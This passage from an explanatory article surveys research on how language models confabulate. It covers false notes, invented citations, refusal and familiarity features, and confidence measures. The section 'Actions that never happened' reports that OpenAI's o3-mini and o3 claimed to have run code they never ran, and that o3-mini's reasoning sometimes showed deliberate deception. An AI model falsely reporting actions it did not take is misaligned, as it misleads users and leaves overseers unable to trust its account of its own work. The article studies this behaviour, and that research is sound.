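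Better notes did not improve results much. The agents solved 3 of the 16 tasks with the new method and 2 with no notes. Those 2 tasks are the best evidence that false notes do harm, because the agents solved both on the first attempt without notes but had needed 7 or 8 attempts with them. Most of the other tasks were probably too hard for the model.

If the records are sound, the mug case resembles clinical confabulation in one important way. The agent acted on its false account and kept to it when the correct information was available, much as the woman in Bern kept believing she had a small child to feed. The agent's error may have a more ordinary cause, since a language model tends to continue the patterns in its context, and every repetition of a false note makes another more likely.

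### Actions that never happened

Models also report doing things that they never did. Halstead and Westover gave OpenAI's o3-mini some code, asked for the result and insisted that the model carry out the algorithm exactly as written. The model could not do this, but claimed that it had. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a larger OpenAI model, o3, had also claimed to have run code that it never ran.

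A model seems to fail at reality monitoring when it writes about running a program, doesn't run it, and later claims that it did. In many systems this claim is easy to check, because every tool use leaves a record.

Halstead and Westover doubt that confusion is always the explanation. Reasoning models such as o3-mini write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Halstead and Westover report that o3-mini's steps frequently reveal deliberate deception. A model that writes that it can't carry out the algorithm and then tells the user that it did has not mistaken an imagined action for a real one. Models that don't write out their reasoning leave no such evidence, and the same false claim could come from confusion, eagerness to please or an attempt to deceive.

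A model's explanation of how it got a result may also change during a conversation, because some chat systems remove its reasoning from the context after each answer. If the user then asks how it got the result, the model has to reconstruct what it did from the answer alone. "I ran the code" is a likely reconstruction, because people who post a program's output have usually run the program.

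## Does a model know where it learned a fact?

Berberette and colleagues asked LLaMA-2, an early model from Meta, to describe detritivores, animals that feed on dead organic matter. It gave a short description, but when they asked for a citation, it named a paper that does not exist and summarised it. They call this source amnesia.

The comparison to source amnesia fits the result better than the cause. A person with source amnesia once heard or read the fact but can no longer recall the occasion, while a model may never have stored anything about the occasion.

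### What training keeps

In pretraining, the model processes passages in batches. For each passage, the training program works out how to change every weight so that the passage's tokens become more likely. It then averages these changes over the batch and applies a small fraction of the result:

new weights = old weights − *η* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *n*

Here *n* is the number of passages, and *g*₁ is the gradient for the first passage, a list of numbers showing how much a small increase in each weight would worsen the predictions for that passage. The small number *η* sets the step size.

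Suppose training on one passage would raise a weight by 3 units and training on another would lower it by 1. Averaging the two changes raises the weight by 1, but many other pairs of passages would give the same result. The next batch then changes the weight again. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) note in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* that factual recall depends on patterns spread across many weights, so each fact doesn't have its own weight that could be labeled with a source.

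Ordinary training also does little to teach the model its sources, because it rewards only predicting the next token. The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) observes that developers don't design current models to link their outputs to source data.

Models learn something about sources when the training text mentions them. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Qwen-2.5 with 7 billion weights and no special training in linking documents to facts. The model had to pick its citations from a list of real titles. On questions about Wikipedia articles, 20% of its citations supported its claims, but on questions about scientific papers, only 0.6% were correct. The gap is partly because a Wikipedia title is usually the name of the article's subject, so the model can guess it.

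### One date, two origins

Suppose a user gives a model a leaflet with the sentence "The lighthouse opened on 3 October 1871" and asks when the lighthouse opened. The date is at a specific place in the context, after a marker showing that the user supplied it. If the user then asks for the source, the model can go back to that place, quote the sentence and name the leaflet. The model may still get the source wrong, as models did in the word-pair tests, even though the context shows where the date came from.

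Now suppose the user supplies no leaflet, and the model learned the date in training from an encyclopedia, a local newspaper and a travel blog. Training on each made the model a little more likely to produce "1871" after words about the lighthouse's opening. The model gives the same date as before, but it can't look back at any of the three texts. It can only name a likely source for such a fact, perhaps the encyclopedia.

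In this case the encyclopedia would be a correct answer. But a model that had learned the date only from the blog would probably name the encyclopedia too, so a correct reference doesn't prove that a model remembers where it learned something.

### Reading the origin from the activations

The two answers look the same, but a probe can often tell them apart. Brink and colleagues built a dataset in which the model could get each answer from only one place. They first checked whether a model could supply a name, such as a town's, without reading the Wikipedia passage that mentioned it. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it; otherwise, they left the name in for the model to read.

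Their best probes scored about 0.95 to 0.96 in three models, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored about 0.66, so the wording explains only part of the probes' success.

A more serious worry is that the answer was in the passage only when the model had to read it there, so the probe might have detected only that the model was repeating a word. To test this, Brink and colleagues gave models questions they could answer from memory, along with a passage that contained the right answer in an unrelated sentence. The score of a simple linear probe fell to 0.72, and that of a more complex one to 0.54. Repetition therefore seems to explain much of the probes' success, though not all of the linear probe's.

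Knowing where an answer came from can help catch mistakes. When a question required the model's own knowledge but the probe indicated that the model had relied on an irrelevant passage, errors were up to 70% more frequent. They were about 30% more frequent when the question required the passage but the model relied on its weights. Such a probe can distinguish a supplied passage from the model's training as a whole, but it can't identify which training document a fact came from.

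### Can the model report which one it used?

A model may not be able to use the information that a probe finds inside it. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can report how strongly stored knowledge and a claim in the context compete inside them. They gave models false claims, such as that the Encyclopaedia Britannica lists New York as the capital of France, and then asked for the capital.

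To measure the competition, they copied activations from the model's reasoning into a separate run and had the model describe what the activations represented. They checked whether each description mentioned Paris or New York. An answer's "belief dominance" is roughly the share of these checks in which it appears. If Paris appears in 900 of 2,000 checks, its dominance is 0.45.

The researchers sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Each model then saw 30 questions with their labels and had to label new questions, without being told what the labels meant. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Llama 3.3 was right 46% of the time about its stored knowledge and 54% about the claim in the context. Gemma 3 scored 48% and 42%, respectively.

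But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, showed that the task doesn't require access to internal states. They trained simple classifiers on the model's unprocessed representations of just two names from each example, such as "France" and "New York". The classifiers received neither the rest of the question nor any sign that it contained a false claim, yet they scored 48% to 57%, matching or beating the models. Singh and colleagues suspect that the names indicate how common a subject is, which affects both how well a model has learned it and how easily a false claim misleads the model.

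The control doesn't prove that the models relied on the names. The classifiers also drew on half of the 900 examples for training, while the models saw only 30. Two other results from Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues seem to favour some access to internal states:

- Each model predicted its own labels better than the other model's, in cases where the two differed. This is the harder result to explain away, but it might only reflect how familiar each model is with the names.
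- When the team added activations for the false answer, Gemma rated that answer's dominance "high" in 47% of cases instead of 17%. Singh and colleagues reply that this would also happen if the model worked out the label from the names and the added activations disturbed one of them.

So the experiment leaves the question open. It also asks for a number that a model would never normally report.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, had four models with 7 to 32 billion weights read a one-sentence document, answer a question and then say whether the answer came from "context" or "knowledge". If the document gave Tokyo as the capital of France, a model would typically answer "Tokyo" and report "context". If the document was about snow on the hills, the model would typically answer "Paris" and report "knowledge". In most conditions, the models gave both the expected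 answer and the expected report at least 92% of the time.

The team then studied how the models did this, using only the cases where the models gave the expected reports. Like Asvin G. and Lindsey in the haggis experiment, they edited the results that a model stores as it reads. Removing or replacing the document after the model had answered never changed the report, so the models were not rereading the document to decide what to report.

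Next, they replaced the stored results for the question and answer with those from another run with the same question and answer but a different document. The model's report then always matched the other run. A model whose only document was about snow would report that "Paris" came from the context. This is a source misattribution, caused by changing a trace of how the model arrived at its answer.

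It is less clear what this trace records. When the document correctly stated that Paris was the capital, the models answered "context", although they had already learned the fact in training and might have given the same answer without the document. The trace may only show that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that such reports are reliable in general. The test also offers only two choices, and "knowledge" is a correct but vague answer, like a person saying they learned a fact somewhere in their past.

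### Teaching a model its sources

Training could also attach sources to facts from the start. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) wrote 100,000 short documents about fictional people and gave each document an identifier made from pieces of those people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained a small model on these documents, then taught it to answer questions and cite the right identifier. They tested it on documents left out of this second stage.

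The position of the identifier mattered a lot. When it appeared once, at the end of a document, the model mostly failed to cite it, probably because it had linked the identifier to the whole text and not to any single fact. It did better if it first recited the rest of the document. When the identifier came after every sentence, the model ranked the right document first for 47% of the questions it answered correctly, or 40% when the identifiers were random numbers. The method also required several copies of each document, each with its sentences in a different order.

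In these documents, each fact appeared in only one place and in a fixed form. Huang and colleagues tried the idea on real web pages, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers, and on newly written fictional documents, using titles as identifiers. Adding the title to the end of each text barely helped. On questions about scientific papers, only 2.4% of the model's citations were correct. The figure rose to 32.6% when training also included many questions and answers that reworded the facts and trained the model to link titles to facts and facts to titles.

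A further test shows why the simpler method failed. After repeated training on the fictional documents, the model could name a document 75% of the time when given the full text, but only 6% when given a question and its own answer. With the richer training, the figures were 95% and 54%. A model can therefore learn to link a document to its title but rarely be able to use that link when someone asks about a fact.

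OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had none of this training, showed the largest gap between the accuracy of its answers and that of its citations. Its answers about the scientific papers scored 93% for accuracy, but none of its citations were correct. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because GPT-4.1 could write any title, while the smaller model had to choose from a list of real ones. The test also accepted only the paper the question was based on, though another paper might have supported the answer. Still, giving such accurate answers without once citing the right source is very much like source amnesia.

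Broader labels are easier to learn. In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each of five training datasets its own tag and taught two models to add the right tag to their answers, which the models did about 96% of the time. This is weak evidence that the models remember their sources, because a separate small classifier did slightly better, at about 98%, and anyone could guess that medical advice came from the medical dataset. When Mo and colleagues restricted answers to a single letter, the tagged models still did well while the outside methods they compared did very badly, but the tagged models could have used the subject of the question to choose the tag.

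Another approach searches for the source from outside, without changing the model. *DataDignity* (2026) tested this with 3,537 made-up encyclopedia articles. Given a question and a model's answer, a ranking program had to find the article that best supported the answer. When the questions were disguised, a program trained for the task put the right article in its top ten more often than the best ordinary text search, by an average of 13 percentage points. Such a tool could be very useful to an auditor, but it needs a copy of the documents and doesn't enable the model to identify its own sources.

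### Invented references

To give a reference, a model needs a link between a fact and its source, which ordinary training doesn't store. Huang and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which chatbots invented 86% to 91% of their references and wrongly attributed 24% to 46% of the real ones. GPT-4o, a later model, invented about a fifth of its references in the literature reviews it wrote for Linardon and colleagues. These studies covered different subjects and counted errors differently, so they give only a rough idea of the trend.

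With search, a model can copy a reference from its context instead of producing one from its weights. Huang and colleagues compared a model that cited from memory, after their richer training, with one that cited documents from a search. The search-based model did better when the search worked well and worse when it worked badly, and combining the two approaches was generally best. Search also exposes a model to false references already in circulation, such as the phantom Williamson article that ChatGPT described as real.

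References can go wrong in several ways, and not all of them are source misattributions:

| What the model gives | What is false | Source misattribution? |
|---|---|---|
| A true fact, credited to a real paper that doesn't contain it | The link between fact and paper | Yes, in the strict sense |
| A true fact, credited to a paper that doesn't exist | The link and the paper | Yes, but the paper is also a fabrication |
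| A reading list that includes a paper that doesn't exist | The paper | Not on this evidence |

In the strict sense, source misattribution occurs only when a model assigns real information to the wrong origin. The models trained by Huang and colleagues had to choose from real titles, so they could make only the first kind of error. Even the best of them usually chose the wrong scientific paper. If LLaMA-2's description of detritivores was accurate, its reply belongs in the second row.

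The Schleider reference belongs in the third, because the model made up the paper itself rather than crediting a known fact to the wrong paper. This could still be another kind of source error, a failure of reality monitoring, if the model treated a title it had just composed as one from its training data.

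## What happens inside a model when it fabricates an answer?

To invent a paper title, a model must first start answering instead of responding "I don't know." The finished reference doesn't show why the model answered. Researchers have studied this step in the activations of several models, and the reasons it goes wrong seem to differ between models.

### A refusal that familiar names switch off

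Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the choice works in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that each tend to appear with one recognisable concept, such as sport or a famous person. They traced how the features strengthen or weaken one another.

One of their questions was which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model doesn't recognise. When Haiku worked as a plain text predictor, it completed the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". As an assistant, it apologised and declined to answer. The researchers explain the refusal like this:

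1. The format of a conversation with an assistant turns on a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
2. The unfamiliar name turns on "unknown name" features, which make the "can't answer" features stronger.
3. Features related to sport push the model to name a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them.

If the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

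The researchers tested this explanation by changing the features directly. When they turned on the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they turned these features down during the question about Jordan, it sometimes began its answer with a word that suggested uncertainty. But turning on the "unknown name" features didn't make it refuse to answer about Jordan, and most of the changes had to be very large to have an interesting effect, so the explanation is probably incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short questions.

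On this account, a model fabricates an answer when a name is familiar but the answer is missing. When researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he didn't write. Some of the "known entity" features were active, though less so than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked for a paper by a less well-known researcher.

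This is the selective gap-filling expected from the comparison with patients. Haiku declined to answer about Batkin, as most patients do about Princess Lolita, but it credited Karpathy with a real paper that he did not write.

### Steering towards and away from refusal

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

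To find the features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations *x* as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands:

*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, each *a* is how active that feature is, and *b* is a constant. Each feature's score was the share of known subjects that activated it minus the share of unknown subjects that did. A feature active for 95% of known subjects and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.9. The best "known" feature was active for the film title "12 Angry Men", and the best "unknown" feature was active for the invented title "20 Angry Men".

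They then used these directions to steer the model. Adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B refuse to answer almost every question about unknown subjects, and it also declined to say where the basketball star LeBron James was born. Adding the "known" direction made it give a date of birth for a player who doesn't exist.

The effects were uneven, with the "known" direction reducing refusals only slightly overall. A different test gives better evidence that refusals depend on this signal. Refusals fell sharply when Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's weights so that no component could produce the "unknown" direction.

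The features came from the version of the model saved before its training as an assistant, yet they affected refusals in the assistant. This suggests that models learn to recognise names in pretraining and that post-training connects this recognition to refusal. The features also affect recall. Adding the "unknown" direction made the components that retrieve facts about a name give that name less weight, even when the model knew the subject.

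### When answering is the default

Not every model declines by default. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that some models often refused to describe people they didn't recognise, while others always produced a confident biography.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied three small models using ConfabQA, a new set of 784 questions. Of these, 143 are about well-known facts, 153 about obscure facts that were probably in the training data, and 488 about events meant to fall after the training data ends. Kazei defines confabulation as a reconstruction that the model doesn't recognise as wrong, but the study counts every wrong answer that isn't a refusal as confabulation, whether or not the model had any sign of the error.

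Qwen3-1.7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered 235 questions correctly and 402 wrongly, and refused to answer the other 147. All the refusals were on questions about recent events. The model answered every question about older facts and got 156 of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong winner of the 1968 Academy Award for Best Actor.

The refusals seem to follow a cue in the questions. Nearly every question about a recent event names a year, and nearly all the refusals open with a phrase about the model's knowledge ending in 2023. The model appears to have learned a rule about recent dates that it can apply without checking whether it has the fact. Similarly, a sailor who has spent a year at sea can say, without searching her memory, that she missed the news, but she can't use this rule to work out whether she knows who won an award in 1968.

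Qwen also applied the rule unevenly. It refused only 37% of the recent questions that it failed to answer correctly, while Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of those it failed. Kazei concludes that Llama behaves more like Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refuses unless something suppresses the refusal, while Qwen answers unless something triggers a refusal.

### Why a probe needs a control

Kazei also trained a probe on Qwen's activations just before the first word of its reply, to predict whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer. Qwen gave a wrong answer in 73% of the 549 cases, so always predicting "wrong answer" would be right 73% of the time. A probe might beat that just by detecting that the question contained "2025", which is visible without looking inside the model, so a higher score would not show that the probe had found anything about the model's knowledge. Singh and colleagues raised the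 same problem when they showed that names alone could predict the internal competition between two answers.

The remedy is to train other classifiers on the question alone, using features such as its words, length, subject and any year it mentions. Only the difference counts:

contribution of the activations = accuracy of the probe − accuracy of the best question-only classifier

The activations' contribution is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of the best classifier that used only the question. It was 7.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B, and 2.2 for Llama, though the Llama figure could be due to chance. When Kazei looked only at Qwen's answers about recent events, the contribution was 9.6 points, so the difference between old and recent questions can't explain Qwen's result.

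As expected, the activations contain this information, since the model is about to write the first word of either a refusal or an answer. It is harder to predict from them whether an answer will be right. With the same control, Qwen's activations improved this prediction by at most about 3 points. On two other sets of questions, Llama's activations improved it by 25 and 21 points, and Qwen's by 4 and 10.

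ConfabQA has flaws that make the exact figures uncertain. An automated check of the recent questions flagged 22 with a wrong answer or a false premise, and 63 groups of near-duplicates. Some of these groups may have had questions in both the training and the test data. Kazei argues that the duplicates would help the question-only classifiers at least as much as the probe.

### Changing the opening words

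To see what the refusal signal controls, Kazei steered Qwen at a single point, just before it began to write. The changes to the activations in this table were about as large as the activations themselves, and each row covers 30 questions.

| Original response | Direction of the push | Replies that opened like a refusal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Towards refusal | 97% | 30% became refusals |
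| Correct answer | Towards refusal | 63% | 57% were still correct |
| Refusal | Away from refusal | 0% | 77% became wrong answers |
| Correct answer | Away from refusal | 0% | 93% were still correct |

Steering changed the opening words far more reliably than the rest of the reply. The model could begin with "As of 2024" and still state a false fact. When Kazei prefilled the opening words without changing the activations, about a third of the wrong answers became refusals, a similar share to steering. Suppressing a refusal rarely revealed a correct answer, because in most cases the fact wasn't available to the model.

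Kazei also searched 32,768 features of Qwen's activations for one that marks fabrications. Several features were typical of refusals, including one for a refusal's opening words, but none was typical of fabrications. The features most associated with wrong answers reflected properties such as topic and phrasing. This suggests that when the model fabricates, it is answering as usual but without a fact it needs. The source monitoring framework similarly treats true and false memories as products of the same process. However, the features captured only about half of the variation in the activations, so the search could have missed a marker.

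### Familiarity without knowledge

A model can recognise a name but have little information about the person. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four sizes of Bielik, a Polish model, on the names of 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. Each model had to identify each person in one sentence.

In every model, a probe distinguished the famous athletes from the invented ones almost perfectly before the answer began, scoring at least 0.99, where guessing would score 0.5. It distinguished famous athletes from obscure ones just as well. Since both of those groups are real, odd-sounding invented names can't explain the probe's success.

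Simpler measures that needed no training did nearly as well. One of them calculates how concentrated the activity in a layer is. If *a*ᵢ is the activation of one unit, then:

*p*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ² / (*a*₁² + *a*₂² + …)

concentration = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + …

The concentration is 1 if only one of four units is active and 0.25 if all four are equally active. The better of this measure and a related one scored between 0.95 and 0.98 for famous and invented athletes.

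Even the smallest model recognised the famous names almost perfectly, but accurate knowledge depended heavily on size. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of famous athletes for whom all five sampled answers were correct was 0, 2, 10 and 19 out of 42. The grading was harsh and penalised some answers that had been cut short, but the number also rose with size under more lenient grading, to 6, 16, 24 and 33. Small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

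Familiarity doesn't guarantee that the stored fact is true, either. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when working in Arabic, and that steering with entity features still worked on this false fact.

The Bielik models almost never declined to answer. Brzezinka counted two refusals and one hedged reply in 2,520 answers, although two-thirds of the answers were about obscure or invented athletes. These fabrications differ from Haiku's mistake about Karpathy because the Bielik models described the invented athletes even though the names had not registered as familiar.

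### Recognising ignorance and declining to answer

Brzezinka's follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), compared the largest model it tested from each of four families, using questions about people and places. Gemma-4-12B refused 779 of 1,600 times, and the other three never refused. One of them, Qwen3-14B, is a larger relative of the model that refused only questions about recent events. The new questions contained no dates, so this fits the idea that dates trigger the refusals.

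Gemma's refusals depended on more than familiarity. It declined to answer 52% to 64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. It seems to have learned to be cautious about biographies in particular.

Brzezinka then steered Gemma along a direction that separated famous athletes from obscure and invented ones. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering towards "familiar" cut refusals about the obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fabricated fluent biographies of them instead. Random steering of the same size garbled the text but produced no refusals. Because the steering continued throughout the answer, the experiment shows that this direction can control refusals but not that it normally does.

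A different direction, found later in the network, separated the questions that Gemma refused from those it answered. Researchers compare two directions *u* and *v* by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos *θ* = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

In Gemma's activations, the directions for recognising a name and refusing to answer had a cosine of −0.14, where 1 means that they point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The two are therefore largely separate. Pushing the activations against the refusal direction roughly halved refusals about unfamiliar athletes.

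In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the smaller Gemma 2 2B. Their probe perfectly separated real subjects from invented ones, such as the country of Norlandia. But one direction that detected invented subjects was about 83° from the direction they used to produce refusals. Adding another direction that detected them made the model fabricate more.

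The angle alone is weak evidence, because Galeone and colleagues found that it doesn't predict which behaviours steering can change. Ferrando and colleagues made the same model refuse almost every time with a different direction, so the later team's failure may partly reflect how and where they steered.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined how ten models weigh answering against declining. They took the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token, and calculated the difference between two of them:

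Δ = highest score for a token that starts an answer − highest score for a token that starts an admission of ignorance

Suppose "The" scores 14 and "Unfortunately" scores 11. Then Δ is 3, and the model will probably answer. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of Δ matched what the model did. For unanswerable questions Δ was lower on average, but it was still positive 27% of the time.

Because each component of a model adds its output to a running total, Nguyen and colleagues could measure each one's contribution to Δ. Components in earlier layers shifted Δ towards answering, and later ones shifted it back, often too little to reverse the effect. A small classifier that used these components as input chose between answering and declining 12.2 percentage points more accurately than the models did. The components therefore contained useful information that was partly lost in the final scores.

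They call this a failure of control rather than knowledge. But when they made the components that favour declining up to 1,000 times stronger, the models gave almost as many unsupported answers as before, so the problem can't simply be that those components are too weak. Many of the questions were unanswerable because a supplied text lacked the answer or because nobody knows it, so the same mechanism may not apply when a model is missing a fact that others know.

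### The feeling of knowing

People also judge whether they know something before they have recalled it. Someone who can't think of an actor's name may still be sure she knows it, which psychologists call the feeling of knowing. In 1965 the psychologist Joseph Hart showed that people who couldn't recall an answer were more likely to pick it out of a list later if they felt they knew it.

Familiar questions can produce a feeling of knowing even when the answer is missing. In 1992 Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter had people decide very quickly whether to recall the answer to an arithmetic problem or work it out. When a problem had the same numbers as one they had practised but a different operation, they often chose to recall an answer they had never learned. Haiku's response to Karpathy's name is similar, because in both cases a familiar part of the question counted as evidence that the answer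 was available.

Someone who feels that she knows a name can search for it and notice that nothing comes to mind. A language model may get no such signal, because it always has a most likely next word, and for some kinds of fact it can easily produce a plausible answer about anyone. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested this with invented subjects and 15 kinds of fact. For some kinds, called linear relations, a model can get from any subject to its answer with roughly the same simple calculation. The more closely a kind of fact fit this pattern, the more often models fabricated answers about it, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.84 in four models.

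When a model lacks a fact, its internal activity can still show some sign of the gap. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in another Gemma model that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, and it separated the two with a score of 0.73. The same feature responds to text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. This finding does not show whether models express this kind of uncertainty in their stated confidence.

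People can also check an answer after it comes to mind, as in the example of Frank and the party. Most of these experiments gave the models little chance to do this. Kazei turned off Qwen's written reasoning, and Brzezinka did the same and asked for one-sentence replies. A model that reasons before answering could consider the ImageNet paper, recall who wrote it and reject it as an answer. The results apply mainly to quick judgements in small models, and the leading models of late 2026 may catch more of these errors.

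### Where the fault lies

Source monitoring is the least likely of the three possible faults. The experiments can't rule out source errors, because nobody asked a model where its answer came from, but the mechanisms they found don't require a source error. The familiar name had already suppressed Haiku's refusal, so Haiku could name the wrong paper without mistaking a guess for a memory. The mistake was about whether an answer was available, not where it came from. We could call it a source error only in a very broad sense, since the model treats familiarity with a person as knowledge of that person's papers.

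Haiku's error is therefore better described as a failure to monitor what information it has. Its refusals follow the internal signal, but that signal tracks how familiar a name is, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has a particular fact.

The Bielik models' activations distinguished invented athletes' names from famous ones, but this signal almost never led to a refusal, and the models described the invented athletes instead. Post-training may never have connected the signal to the decision to answer, so these descriptions don't show that the models noticed their ignorance and ignored it. Qwen3-1.7B had learned to refuse, but mostly in response to dates.

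The model's training probably determines which fault matters more. A model that almost never declines to answer will fabricate answers even about names it doesn't recognise. If training teaches it to decline in those cases, a larger share of the remaining fabrications should involve people and subjects it recognises but lacks a particular fact about. The Schleider reference looks like one of these, although nobody has traced how the model produced it.

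## Does a model's confidence give its fabrications away?

Most chatbot users see only the model's answers. A sign of ignorance in the activations helps them only if it also affects how sure the model seems. Researchers measure a model's confidence in at least three ways, and these can give different results for the same answer.

### Token probability, agreement and stated confidence

A developer can calculate how likely a model's answer was from the probabilities of its tokens. But this number mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A model that always names the right capital of France may still divide the probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris", so each wording looks fairly unlikely.

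Averaging a model's confidence over a sentence can also hide uncertainty about the part that matters most. Suppose a model writes 20 tokens about the cancer drug sotorasib. It gives 19 of them a probability of 99% each, but only 50% to the letter that distinguishes KRAS G12C from KRAS G12D. The average is still about 97%.

A researcher can avoid both problems by asking the same question several times and checking how often the answers mean the same thing.

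The simplest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask for it as a percentage, but a model writes "90%" the same way it writes anything else, so the figure may have little to do with how often it is right. In the word-pair tests, for example, the models' average confidence ratings were almost identical for right and wrong source judgements.

### Calibrated but unhelpful

A model is well calibrated if the answers it marks as 60% certain turn out to be right 60% of the time. That still may not tell a user which answers to believe. Take two models that each answer 100 questions and get 60 right:

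| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 60% on every answer | 90% on 60 answers, 15% on 40 |
| Right answers | 60 of 100 | 54 of the 60, and 6 of the 40 |
| Calibration | Perfect | Perfect |
| Type 2 AUC | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The first model's percentages are accurate on average but don't help a user find its 40 wrong answers. With the second model, a user who ignores every answer marked 15% avoids 34 wrong answers and loses only six right ones.

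The first model's calibration is also fragile. If it kept saying 60% on a harder set of questions, it would be overconfident.

### Ten answers to one question

Farquhar and colleagues measure agreement between answers with semantic entropy, which takes three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, usually ten, with random sampling.
2. Another program compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other.
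3. The researchers compute the entropy of the groups, using the same formula as for the next token but with meanings in place of tokens:

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

In the simplest version, *p* is the share of answers in each group. Suppose someone asks a model ten times when the lighthouse from the earlier example opened:

| Year in the answer | Number of answers | *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
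| 1871 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 1874 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 1869 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The semantic entropy is the sum of the last column, 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers gave the same year and 2.30 if all ten gave different years. A program that compared only the wording would calculate 2.30 if no two answers were worded identically, even if they all gave 1871.

Stard10 is a protein that carries fats within cells. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Meta's LLaMA 2 what stard10 does, the model answered once that it blocks a signalling pathway called mTOR, once that it regulates the cell's internal skeleton, and once that it blocks the exchange of genetic material between chromosomes. Each answer sounds like a textbook, but the disagreement between them shows that the model has no settled answer.

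The team tested the method on six models and five sets of questions, on subjects including trivia, biology and arithmetic. On average it scored 0.790 at separating wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Entropy computed from token probabilities scored 0.691. A third method, which showed the model its answer beside some alternatives and measured the probability it gave to the word "True", scored 0.698. This third method seemed to improve with larger models, so its gap may be smaller for current models, which are far more capable than those in the study.

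The method also raises false alarms. LLaMA 2 correctly dated the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service to 1 October 1998, but one of its other answers gave only the year, so the program put the two in different groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, add that the groups can depend on the order in which the program compares the answers. They propose letting an answer belong partly to several groups.

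### Fabrications that do not vary

Semantic entropy can't detect a false answer that the model gives every time. If all ten answers give 1874 as the year the lighthouse opened, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if all ten gave the right year.

Kim and colleagues use "confabulations" as a technical term for persistent errors, and they measured how common these are in two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the models' errors persisted through every rewording of the question, and the models never admitted uncertainty. For another 62%, the models answered at least one version correctly.

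Adding an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain cut the share of persistent errors from 36% to 4%. The share of errors for which the model admitted uncertainty at least once, but never got the answer right, rose from 2% to 32%. So most of the errors that had seemed persistent were partly due to instructions that gave the model no option to express doubt.

Seven detection methods based on uncertainty missed an average of 50% of the few errors that remained, compared with 36% of the errors that rewording could fix. Without the extra instruction, the methods had missed both kinds about equally often. The 50% figure is only a rough guide, because results varied widely between methods and the remaining errors were only 4% of the total.

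The same methods gave their highest scores to questions on which the model expressed uncertainty at least once. A detector can therefore look successful mainly by finding uncertainty that a simple instruction would also have revealed. For persistent errors, methods based on a model's activations worked better than those based on its words.

Persistent errors are also harder to correct. Methods that gave the models outside information corrected about 20% of those they detected, and the other methods corrected almost none.

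Semantic entropy would detect some of these errors. A model that confidently gives a different wrong answer to each version of a question also counts as persistently wrong, and its answers would have high entropy. The study therefore doesn't give the exact share of fabrications that a model repeats, whether in the same words or only with the same meaning.

### How often current models guess

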